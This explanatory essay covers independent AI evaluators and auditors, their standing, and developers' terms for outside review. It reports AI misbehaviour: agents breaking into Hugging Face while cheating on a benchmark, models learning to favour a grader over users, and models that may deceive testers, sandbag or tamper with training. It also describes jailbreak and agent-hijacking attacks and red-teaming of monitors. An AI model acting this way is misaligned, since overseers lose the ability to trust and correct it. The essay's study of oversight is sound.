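# The standing of independent AI auditors and evaluators: how developers respond to outside checks

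## AI developers, their outside evaluators, and what legitimacy and accountability mean

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They mostly test these models themselves, but since 2023 a few outside organisations have tested them too, and some now also examine how the companies manage risk. Most of these outside organisations are nonprofits or small firms, and two are government institutes. None can fine a developer or forbid it to release a model.

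AI developers say that they work for everyone. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, described its mission in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) as "ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity". OpenAI uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to be "publicly accountable" for its decisions. A company with such a mission can tell any critic that it already works in the public interest, which raises the question of what gives an outsider the right to judge it.

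Standing is the recognised right to examine a developer and to have one's findings count. In the debate, outsiders' claims to it rest on four grounds: the developer invited them in; they know how to test a model and have less reason than the developer to want a good result; a law gives them authority; or the people who carry the risk are entitled to an answer, whether or not the developer agrees. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) starts from the people who carry the risk. Users, insurers, investors and governments live with the effects of these systems but can see little of how the companies build them. Several of the paper's 48 authors work for the organisations that would do the auditing, which is a reason to read its case for more auditing with some care, but its definitions are useful.

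### Evaluation, verification and audit

Brundage and colleagues define evaluation as any activity that measures or describes a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. For example, Apollo Research, a group that looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models, assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage in July 2026. It also compared the model with pre-release versions and other recent OpenAI models, according to its page *Scheming research*. The assessment produced a finding about the model and did not require a prior claim from OpenAI.

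Verification means checking whether a claim is true. When Anthropic published a risk report in February 2026, METR, a nonprofit evaluator, reviewed the section on AI that automates research and development. METR had a version that included five passages redacted from the public text, a draft of an internal review, and Anthropic's replies to more than two dozen questions.

An audit is a systematic check of an organisation's claims or practices against a standard, using information that the public cannot see. For example, an accountant goes through a company's books and says whether its published accounts follow the accounting rules. AI has no close equivalent yet because no standard exists for what a rigorous audit of a frontier developer involves, as Krywko reported in September 2026 in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Brundage and colleagues propose that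 auditors use the company's own safety policies, the applicable regulations and the industry's best practice. The company's own policies are the easiest of these to find but the least reliable, because the company being audited wrote them. Brundage and colleagues also grade audits on four "assurance levels", according to how much the auditor takes on trust, and place the best current work in AI on the lowest. Only at the highest level could an auditor rule out that the company had deceived it about something important.

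Reviewers also differ in how they are tied to the developer. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel distinguish first-party review, which the developer does in-house, from second-party review by someone under contract to it and third-party review by someone with no contract. OpenAI's tests under its Preparedness Framework, the company's internal rulebook for dangerous capabilities, are first-party. The six weeks that Transluce, another nonprofit, agreed in November 2026 to spend inside OpenAI are second-party because there is an agreement and OpenAI approves the staff who come. Andy Zou, Zico Kolter and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, did third-party work for an attack they published in July 2023. Without needing any company's permission, they used openly available models to find strings of text that, when added to a forbidden request,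 also got ChatGPT and some of its rivals to comply.

Longpre and Appel allow for grey areas, such as a government institute with a voluntary agreement. Common usage is looser, and when a developer writes "third-party", it nearly always means an outsider with whom it has an arrangement. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, OpenAI called METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs "independent third party labs", though it had given them early access to the model in question. On Longpre and Appel's stricter scale, they were second parties.

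### Who the evaluators are

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is probably the best-known outside evaluator. It measures how long a task a model can carry out on its own, and now lists risk assessments, tests of monitoring systems and incident investigations among its projects. Apollo Research studies scheming, which its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) defines as AI models covertly subverting their developers in pursuit of unintended goals. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes Redwood Research as a nonprofit that works on the risk that people lose control of AI systems, and SecureBio as a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, where the fear is that they might help someone make a weapon. Transluce describes itself in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* as a nonprofit laboratory that studies model behaviour,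 from rogue agents to child safety, and builds open tools for others who do the same.

Other evaluators are businesses. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model as it computes. Its researchers will analyse models at OpenAI during training. Goodfire will publish its findings, but their "primary audience" is OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Its role is therefore closer to a technical consultant's than an inspector's. Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, tests how models could be used for hacking. Accenture, the consulting firm, entered the field through Faculty, a London AI company it agreed to buy in January 2026. Accenture has evaluators inside Anthropic. AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, by contrast, works on how others should audit. Its founder, Miles Brundage,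 who once led policy research at OpenAI, is the first author of *Frontier AI Auditing*.

The two government bodies are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, the American measurement and standards agency. UK AISI says it works with developers to help governments understand AI's risks and to help the companies secure their systems. NIST likewise says CAISI's scientists assist American developers. Both bodies have state backing, but they get access to models through voluntary agreements, much as METR does.

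The field of independent AI auditing and evaluation is small. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for legislation on AI checks, gave NPR an estimate of a few dozen organisations worldwide. People move between these organisations and the AI companies, and who pays whom is contentious.

### Legitimacy and accountability

A body has legitimacy when those concerned believe its authority is proper. This differs from legal power, since an inspector can have a warrant without respect, or the reverse. The sociologist Mark Suchman's 1995 article *Managing Legitimacy* distinguishes three kinds. A body has pragmatic legitimacy when its audience accepts it because they benefit from it. It has moral legitimacy when they judge that it does the right thing, by fair procedures and with suitable people. Cognitive legitimacy, the subtlest kind and the hardest to acquire, means that people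 take the body for granted and would find its absence odd.

AI evaluators have a fair amount of pragmatic legitimacy, at least with developers, who have good reason to welcome outsiders who find security flaws in their products. OpenAI reports that in July 2025 CAISI's staff found two such flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer and websites on a user's behalf. The staff at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but then combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents. The resulting attack worked about half the time and would have let an intruder control the computer session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day.

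A good argument supports the moral legitimacy of outside evaluation. Brundage and colleagues point out that a developer decides whether its own product is safe while racing to sell it, that its safety teams come under pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early, and that close-knit groups talk themselves out of doubts. This argument shows that someone other than the developer should judge the product's safety, but not that METR or Accenture should. Each evaluator has to earn that role by being independent and competent.

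The field has almost no cognitive legitimacy, the kind of acceptance that means nobody questions why a bank's accountants examine its ledgers. Evaluators told NPR that there are no standards for how they work with developers, or even for what goes into their reports.

Accountability requires more than transparency. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, gave the usual definition in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). An actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These can be formal, such as a fine or a dismissal, or informal, such as a ruined reputation. A company that posts a safety report on its website has been transparent, but it is held to account only if others can question it about the report and it may face consequences as a result.

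METR's position at Anthropic since October 2026 is close to that of an evaluator that can publish its findings but cannot impose penalties. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk staff. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR may publish its assessments without prior approval, with limited redactions for things such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture.

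In Bovens's terms, Anthropic is the actor, and METR meets many of the requirements of a forum because it gets explanations, can ask questions and can publish its judgement. It falls short of being a full forum because Anthropic chose to take on the obligation to explain itself, and METR cannot impose consequences. If METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to run, Anthropic could still run it. Any penalty has to come from people who read the report and have power of their own, such as customers, investors, legislators or a court. It may therefore be more accurate to call METR an informant to a larger forum. That role is useful because legislators are not going to read a model's training logs themselves. But the arrangement holds a developer to account only as far as those readers exist and are willing to act.

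Evaluators can hope for legitimacy with the developer and with the public, but the two conflict. Anthropic benefits most from findings it can address quietly, while the public benefits most from findings Anthropic would rather not see published. An evaluator that depends on both the developer's goodwill and the public's trust will eventually have to give up some of one to keep the other.

### Missions and internal guardians

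A developer can answer that it has its own safeguards. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI says that its primary fiduciary duty is to humanity. It also promises to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shares its values, takes safety seriously and comes close to AGI first. OpenAI began as a nonprofit. Since a reorganisation in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has controlled the business by appointing its directors.

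The business is a public benefit corporation, as Anthropic is. Delaware law requires the directors of such a company to weigh shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit and the interests of the people its conduct affects. Anthropic added a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect some of its board members. The founders designed that share of the board to grow into a majority.

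These structures let directors give up profit for the sake of safety without breaching their duty to shareholders. However, only shareholders with holdings above a set size can sue to enforce the balance between the two, so the public has no legal way to insist on it.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a Safety Advisory Group inside the company, overseen by a Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board. OpenAI set up the committee in May 2024 and made it independent that September, with a new chair, Zico Kolter, who had published the attack on chatbots the year before. OpenAI's leaders must brief the committee on the safety evaluations of major models. No outside evaluator can delay a release, but the committee can do so until it is satisfied, according to Quartz's *OpenAI's new safety committee has some suggestions*.

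Yet the committee is a forum for holding OpenAI's managers to account, since they explain themselves to it and may face its veto, but to everyone else it is part of OpenAI. It does not have to tell the public what it heard or why it let a model through. It relies on the managers for much of its information, and its members share responsibility for the decisions an outsider would want to question.

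The difference matters in practice because OpenAI makes the committee the final step in disputes with its assessors. Under the terms Transluce published, a dispute over access or redactions goes first to a contact person at OpenAI, then to the company's executives and the committee. The committee receives the unredacted findings, and the terms name no arbiter outside OpenAI.

The record of internal guardians is also mixed. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he "was not consistently candid" with it. He was back within days, after most of the staff had threatened to leave. The board had the undisputed legal right to dismiss him but could not make the dismissal last. The episode can still be read as proof that the board had real power, since no outsider has ever imposed anything comparable on an AI company. The court in which California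 sued OpenAI in November 2026 is closer to an external forum in Bovens's full sense, because OpenAI will have to answer there whether it wishes to or not. ITPro reported that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged some 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

### From GPT-4 to the pledges of September 2026

OpenAI dates its support for outside tests of unreleased models to GPT-4, which it launched in March 2023. The team that later became METR had tested early versions of that model for dangerous autonomous abilities. The team had no access to the final version and no way to train the model further, and it said it would need both before anyone could rely on its judgement. METR has since described its work from that period as informal pilots.

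On 21 July 2023, OpenAI and other leading developers made voluntary commitments on safety, security and trust. OpenAI also had a joint Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft, its main investor. The board had to approve the release of any model above a certain capability and had already reviewed GPT-4. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute that November. In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST announced that the institute would suggest safety improvements to both companies under these agreements. In 2025, the British institute was renamed the AI Security Institute and the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and both continued testing.

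Developers gave outside evaluators deeper access that year, and the evaluators' focus was shifting from the models to the companies. UK AISI spent the summer attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, with some protections switched off to speed up the work, and submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. METR reviewed a pilot risk report by Anthropic using unredacted internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees.

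In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and METR was among the outsiders who investigated. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access like that of the companies' own risk teams and a right to publish. Altman promised the same for OpenAI. By the end of the month, both companies had signed a White House accord that commits them to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

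## The developers' case for outside review on agreed terms

When frontier developers object to outside review, they usually object to its terms rather than to the review itself. In their view, outside review makes a company's safety claims easier to believe, but the company and the reviewer should agree on what the reviewer will test, see and publish before the work starts.

The developers' case for outside review begins with the limits of their own reports. Anthropic's model cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, yet Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball (2026), *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Publishing more pages would not help, since readers would still have only the company's word that it had left out nothing important. CNA's *Anthropic, Accenture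 to invest $2 billion in AI model evaluation* reports that OpenAI promised regular reports on worrying model behaviour that month, and these would have the same limit. OpenAI also gave a more practical reason for letting outsiders in, writing in a November 2026 announcement quoted by ITPro that assessors with access to its systems can "uncover failures we may not have anticipated".

### Reasons for setting limits

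Some of what a reviewer needs to see would also help an attacker or a rival. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that when Anthropic explained its use of evaluators in October 2026, it said it wanted to answer for its conduct without disclosing everything. The company regards details of its training methods and computing power as trade secrets. Evaluators may also work for several developers, so a leak could reach a competitor.

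Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, made a better argument for secrecy a few weeks later. METR had just published an analysis which found that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, and Anthropic had redacted a good deal of it. In a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. But he argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster and so worsen the risks METR was worried about. Someone with no interest in Anthropic's profits could agree with that. But he also called the material commercially sensitive, and readers cannot tell which of the two reasons led Anthropic to redact a given passage.

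Developers also say that their own staff understand the systems best. The fullest statement of the companies' position is *Third-Party Assessments*, published in August 2025 by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. The Forum credits internal teams with "deep knowledge of their systems and development processes" and points out that small changes in a question's wording or a model's settings can change a test result. A reviewer who reruns a test and gets a different result therefore needs the developer's notes to tell whether the developer or the reviewer made a mistake.

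This argument supports outside access as much as it supports limits on it. Anthropic itself reasons that regulators place examiners inside large banks because a bank knows its own risks better than any observer. It admits that the comparison is imperfect, and one difference is that banks do not choose their examiners.

The last reason is the lack of standards. Anthropic told the US government in its *AI Accountability Policy Comment* (2023) that no robust and comprehensive process existed for evaluating advanced AI systems. Two years later the Forum reported that assessors still designed their studies so differently that their results were hard to compare. Without a common method, two competent evaluators can test the same model and publish findings that seem to contradict each other. If they fix the scope beforehand, readers at least know which question each of them answered. This is a good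 reason to put the terms in writing, but it doesn't settle who should draft them.

### The Frontier Model Forum's three functions

The Forum sorts outside assessments by what they do for the developer: confirmation, robustness or supplementation.

In confirmation, an outside reviewer checks work the developer has already done. The reviewer may rerun tests, ask whether a test measures what the developer claims, or examine the reasoning that led from the results to the decision to release. Suppose a developer uses questions about laboratory protocols to test whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon. The reviewer would ask whether those questions cover the steps that hold weapon-makers back, or only general microbiology.

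METR did this kind of review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in which Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim, though the risk could still be low. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered a companion document on the same model, was more favorable, finding the evidence generally clear but in need of more analysis in some places. An invited reviewer can therefore tell a company that its argument fails, though the evidence here is two reviews by one evaluator of one company.

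In robustness work, outsiders test the same safety claims with methods they choose themselves. The Forum's examples include METR's tasks for measuring whether a model can do AI research on its own and Apollo Research's techniques for detecting scheming. Robustness work also includes attacks on a model's safeguards, such as those UK AISI carried out on OpenAI's safeguards in 2025. The Forum is frank about these attacks for an industry body, saying that training a model to behave well often changes it only superficially and leaves harmful abilities accessible, and that determined attackers can achieve more than developers expect.

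Supplementation means lending the developer skills or staff it lacks. For example, experienced hackers can judge whether a model's cyber abilities would make a real attack easier, which AI researchers may not know. Goodfire's work at OpenAI is another example. An outsider in this role helps build the developer's own assessment, and it is not obvious why the outsider's judgement of the company should count.

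The Forum leaves the developer to decide which of these it needs, when, and in what depth. It says that outside assessments "complement – but do not replace" internal processes. It allows that employees who are sufficiently independent of the testing teams could do some of the robustness work, for which an outsider's independence is then useful but not essential. It says outsiders should first prove that they can keep secrets, and should then receive "only the minimum information necessary", with training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) protected. On this account, an evaluator has standing because a developer invited it and because it knows something useful, without reference to the people who bear the risk.

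### The pledges of September 2026

Thirteen months after the Forum's report, Amodei proposed going well beyond the minimum. Each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) both during training and in the finished product. Anthropic immediately committed to this and called on governments to require other companies to do the same. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) adds that the evaluators would have direct access to employees and would publish without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information, but not findings that were merely unfavourable.

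Amodei also wanted evaluators to support his larger proposal that companies slow the improvement of their models together. He called embedded evaluators the key to verifying any such promise. A company that slows down needs to know that its rivals have too, and it is unlikely to take their word for it. Developers therefore have a selfish reason to want outsiders in one another's offices, which makes the pledge easier to believe than a plea for public trust.

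Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Altman matched the pledge. OpenAI then set out principles for third-party assessments. According to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, OpenAI wants companies and assessors to agree on scope and access before testing and to disclose methods and conflicts of interest. Assessors would control their findings, and companies could protect sensitive information.

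The last two principles conflict when a finding rests on sensitive information, as findings about how a company trains its models often will. This conflict arose quickly. Reuters' sources said that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators published. OpenAI replied that it did not want approval rights over the full text of reports, and Anthropic said the sources' account was not accurate for all its discussions.

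In mid-October, according to Clubic's summary, Anthropic set out four requirements for evaluators. They need deep expertise, including an understanding of how a test can go wrong, for instance when a model only pretends to share its developers' aims. They must be independent, with no shares in the company and no financial or operational reliance on it. They also need access that extends to training and safeguards, and the freedom to publish. These requirements are demanding, but Anthropic decides who meets them, and the first evaluator it named was Accenture, already a business partner.

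### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and Trump has called it "morally binding". The signatories promise four layers of control: safeguards and monitoring during training and deployment, an internal team to check that these work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board.

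The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the clause on outside review. Each company will work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", who will assess whether its controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". This means as the company intended, so an evaluator could satisfy the clause by confirming that the controls work as designed, without asking whether they are strong enough. Under the clause on the board committee, the committee receives the evaluator's reports.

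Under the accord, the companies will meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and they accept that it may make sense to turn these steps into law later. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord creates no common auditor and prescribes no method of testing. The accord has still had some effect, because OpenAI cited it in November when it announced its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

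### What Google, Meta and xAI have done

Besides signing, Google and Meta let METR test internal models for its first *Frontier Risk Report*, as did Anthropic and OpenAI. The report examined whether AI agents might deliberately cause harm inside the companies that build them. METR could read the models' chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers) and review unpublished evidence about how well the companies controlled their agents. It wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which unpublished evidence METR could disclose, but had no editorial control over the public report.

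Google and Meta have been vaguer about embedded evaluators. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, supported Amodei's proposal. But of the rival leaders Alberto names as supporters in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, only Altman made the same commitment. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord "a significant positive step". As far as the public record to early December 2026 shows, neither Google nor Meta has promised employee-like access or named the evaluator it will use under the accord.

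xAI's record is thinner still. Elon Musk answered Amodei's essay with "Dario is right" and promised nothing specific. METR did not list xAI among the participants in its risk report, and no pledge by xAI to take in embedded evaluators has come to light. It may have arrangements that it has not announced, but an unannounced arrangement does nothing for the credibility that developers say they want from outside review.

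### Invite, invite with conditions, contest, ignore

A developer can invite an outside evaluator to work freely or under conditions. It can also contest the evaluator's competence, independence or findings, or ignore the evaluator altogether. Ignoring the evaluator has no consequences for the developer as long as no law or customer requires a response.

None of the six signatories has invited outside evaluators without conditions. Anthropic comes closest with METR, which is allowed to object publicly to redactions. It is stricter with newer evaluators. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that SecureBio, for instance, needs approval to publish. OpenAI also sets conditions, matching access to "what each evaluation needs", which is a looser promise than employee-level access. Google and Meta belong in the same group because of their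 work with METR, though they have committed to less in future. On the evidence so far, xAI has mostly ignored evaluators, apart from signing the accord. Nvidia is hard to place because it mainly makes chips and, apart from its signature, has no recorded dealings with an outside evaluator.

None of the six developers has a documented habit of contesting the evaluators it invites, which is unsurprising when it chose them. They may treat uninvited critics differently. The sharpest attack on an evaluator's independence came from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, he was among critics who questioned METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR says that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. In the same weeks, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed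 embedded evaluators but warned against leaving oversight to a few organisations.

No major developer appears to deny outright that outsiders may judge it. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, came closest in September 2026. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports him saying that a company should not release a product unless it is confident the product is safe. That leaves the judgement with the company, yet Nvidia signed the accord the same month.

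The developers accept that an evaluator may look inside the company and, in some cases, tell the public what it found, but they keep the decision to release a model for themselves. The fact that they don't openly reject outside review proves little, because a company preparing to sell shares to the public has little to gain from announcing that nobody may check its work. It can get much the same result by accepting review in principle and then limiting what the reviewer sees.

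### Whether a company can set the terms of its own examination

The obvious objection is that nobody should write the rules for their own examination. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself at all, and notes that Amodei, who is proposing the terms, runs the company that is winning the race and preparing to go public. Even if Amodei is sincere, his company benefits from the arrangement he designed. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". Evaluators who know that an unfavorable report could be their last are under pressure even if the developer never threatens them.

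Amodei does not really dispute the principle. He wrote in November that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", a line quoted in thezvi's blog post *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. In June 2026, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* had already called for compulsory testing by qualified third parties and, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*, for a government agency with the power to block or withdraw dangerous models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) then listed auditing and embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation. On this view, terms set by the company are a stopgap. No American law yet puts evaluators inside AI companies, so for now evaluators without a company's invitation must work from whatever it chooses to publish.

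Some evidence supports this reply. METR told Anthropic that the company's case on automated research did not hold up. It also reported that Anthropic was speeding up while its chief executive was calling for a slowdown. Anthropic still invited METR back, which a developer that wanted only flattery would have been unlikely to do.

But the reply is only an argument that invited review is better than none. It gives no reason why the developer should have the final say on redactions or be the only one to choose the evaluator. METR and Redwood Research have also supplied evidence for Chowdhury's point. After their investigation at OpenAI, they stood by their findings, but said that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report. Developers can also scale back voluntary promises. By December thezvi,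 who had praised the pledges of employee-like access, judged that they had "not entirely survived contact with reality", because companies that are happy to have their safety work inspected still have intellectual property to hide.

The developers' argument that reviews need agreed terms because standards are missing should weaken as standards appear. But under the accord, the companies will meet to write those standards, so the developers that now negotiate the terms of their own reviews will also help draft the rules that replace them.

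## The evaluators' case for deep access and control of their own findings

METR, Apollo Research and their allies work with developers by invitation, but they think an evaluator has standing only when it knows how to test an AI system, can see enough of the system and the company to do so, gains nothing from a good result, and can publish what it finds. They ask for all of these together because each is of little use without the others. An expert who sees only the finished model may not know how the company trained it, and an expert with full access but no right to publish cannot inform people outside the company.

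### What *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes

Brundage and colleagues set out this view at length, though not every contributor endorses every claim. They define a frontier AI audit as a rigorous check by outsiders who have "deep, secure access to non-public information". The auditors check a developer's claims about safety and security, and how well its systems and practices meet relevant standards. The definition covers companies whose models are at most a year behind the best, mainly those that do not release their models' weights.

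An auditor needs non-public information because the public version of a product may reveal little about the risk. A company might use its most dangerous model only in-house, or sell it with fewer guardrails to a few customers. It might stop describing its safeguards so that criminals cannot learn how to get past them. As systems grow more complex, their final answers also reveal less about how the systems produced them, and a capable enough model might deceive its testers or deliberately do badly on a test.

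Brundage and colleagues argue that AI currently gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or the food supply. Most outside assessors work from public information and public products. Readers of a published test result usually can't tell the exact test conditions, whether the result would hold in other conditions, or whether somebody softened or withheld a bad finding. When a developer does grant more access, it typically uses a one-off contract that the public rarely sees, and it can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Auditors of listed companies also see confidential material, but they follow common rules, so investors know roughly what a signed opinion means.

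The comparison with other industries also answers developers' worries about their secrets. Companies already show confidential material to their accountants, firms thinking of buying them, hackers hired to test their security and product-testing laboratories. An AI developer could let a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive documents on its premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement. It could also have an AI system summarise documents that no outsider may read, although the auditor would then have to trust the summary.

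Unlike hired hackers or a buyer's lawyers, who report to their clients, the evaluators want to report to the public. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's executives and board, and in some cases to a regulator, while the public might get a summary or a redacted version. The public would have to trust that this version was fair, so the auditor's independence matters a great deal. Auditors would therefore disclose their financial relationships with developers, and anyone moving between a developer and an auditor would have to wait out a cooling-off period. Standard contract terms would stop a company from shopping around for a lenient auditor. The company could correct factual errors, but the auditor would choose the methods and could change the scope in response to what it found.

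Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover the whole company as well as its models. Auditors would look at deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or user data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. A model can pass every test its developer sets and still do damage because a thief copies it, or because nobody has the job of reading the monitoring alerts. They also want findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them stop being true. If an auditor approves a system on the assumption that a certain safeguard is running, and the company later removes that safeguard, nobody should go on citing the approval.

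### The four assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by AI Assurance Level (AAL) because two auditors can reach the same conclusion on very different evidence. At higher levels, the auditor checks more things directly, so the audit tends to cost more and take longer.

At AAL-1, the level of today's best audits, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. A reader can conclude that the system behaved as reported if the company told the auditor the truth. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a starting point for frontier AI generally.

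Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. At this level the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risk across the whole company. A reader could then draw conclusions about how the company manages risk, which a test of one model can't support. At AAL-3 the auditor makes fewer assumptions and checks more of the company's systems and processes directly. This gives a reader more reason to think the auditor has caught the company's honest mistakes, but a company set on deceiving the auditor might still succeed. The auditor can rule out serious deception only at AAL-4. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4, for technical and organisational reasons, and Brundage and colleagues want developers and auditors to start running pilots.

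How long the auditor stays also depends on what it is examining. Governance and safety culture change slowly, so auditors could study them in depth at intervals and return after a major release or a serious incident. They would use software to monitor fast-changing settings continuously.

Suppose a developer claims that its monitoring system watches every use of its newest model inside the company. At AAL-1, the developer might give the auditor a list of the teams and tools that use the model, a description of the monitor and a sample of its records. The auditor could plant misbehaviour in some test sessions and see whether the monitor flagged it. If it did, a reader may conclude that the monitor works where the auditor tested it. But the auditor would have to rely on the developer's list to check that the monitor covers every use, and would struggle to find a use that the developer had left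 off, by mistake or on purpose.

At AAL-4 the auditor would have to build that list itself. One way would be to account for all the company's computing hardware, checking what each group of chips was doing and looking for activity with no matching record in the monitor. The auditor would also need to know that nobody had edited the records, and would choose which engineers to question. If everything matched, a reader could conclude that the company was not hiding any significant unmonitored use. Nobody can do this yet, because a large developer runs an enormous number of jobs, and an outsider who could inspect them all would learn almost everything the company wants to keep secret.

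Evaluators have already done something like the planted-misbehaviour test. METR reported in March 2026 that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems. In October it reported that a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring. The testers found new vulnerabilities in both exercises. This is good evidence that outsiders with access can find vulnerabilities that insiders have missed, though it doesn't show how many remain.

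### Testing before the model is finished

Until recently, outside evaluators often got a model shortly before its public release, after the company had finished training it. METR argued in January 2025 that testing before release was not an adequate way to manage risk, since a model can be dangerous before the public uses it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) develops the argument. Some of the worst risks may arise while the company is using the model internally. A model with the wrong goals might start running somewhere in the company without permission, or tamper with the training of its successor. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as what staff do when a monitor raises an alarm, which nobody can learn by questioning the model. The model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it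 otherwise would.

Apollo Research's main example is the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. The agents responsible were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark while OpenAI ran them internally, so a test of a finished product probably could not have caught the problem. Embedded evaluators might not have caught it either, because OpenAI's own staff already had the kind of access that evaluators are asking for and the attack still happened. The evaluators also need to argue that outsiders would look for different things or speak up sooner. The vulnerabilities that METR and Redwood found lend that argument some support.

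Apollo Research has better evidence from training itself. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes joint work with OpenAI on reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores a model's attempts and the model learns to score higher. As this training went on, models could increasingly favour what the grader preferred over the user's instructions or the stated preferences of OpenAI's leaders. A tester who sees only a model's final version might detect this preference but would have trouble telling when it appeared or what caused it.

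Apollo Research wants outsiders to carry out "training-run assessments" as a standard part of AI safety. The assessor would examine saved versions of the model from different points in training, records of its attempts at training tasks, the rewards it received, and how the developer responded to warning signs. A developer that notices a model cheating can keep training until the cheating no longer shows up, but the model may have stopped cheating or may have learned to hide it, and the finished model can look the same in both cases. Apollo Research intends to carry out such assessments itself, so it stands to gain if developers accept the need for them.

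### Apollo Research's claim-based assessments

An evaluator with this much access has to decide what to look for. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, published by Apollo Research on 30 September 2026, proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify the developer's safety claims and report the result publicly. The principles cover only the risk that people lose control of a scheming model, and Apollo Research calls them a minimal starting point. It warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on developers' decisions.

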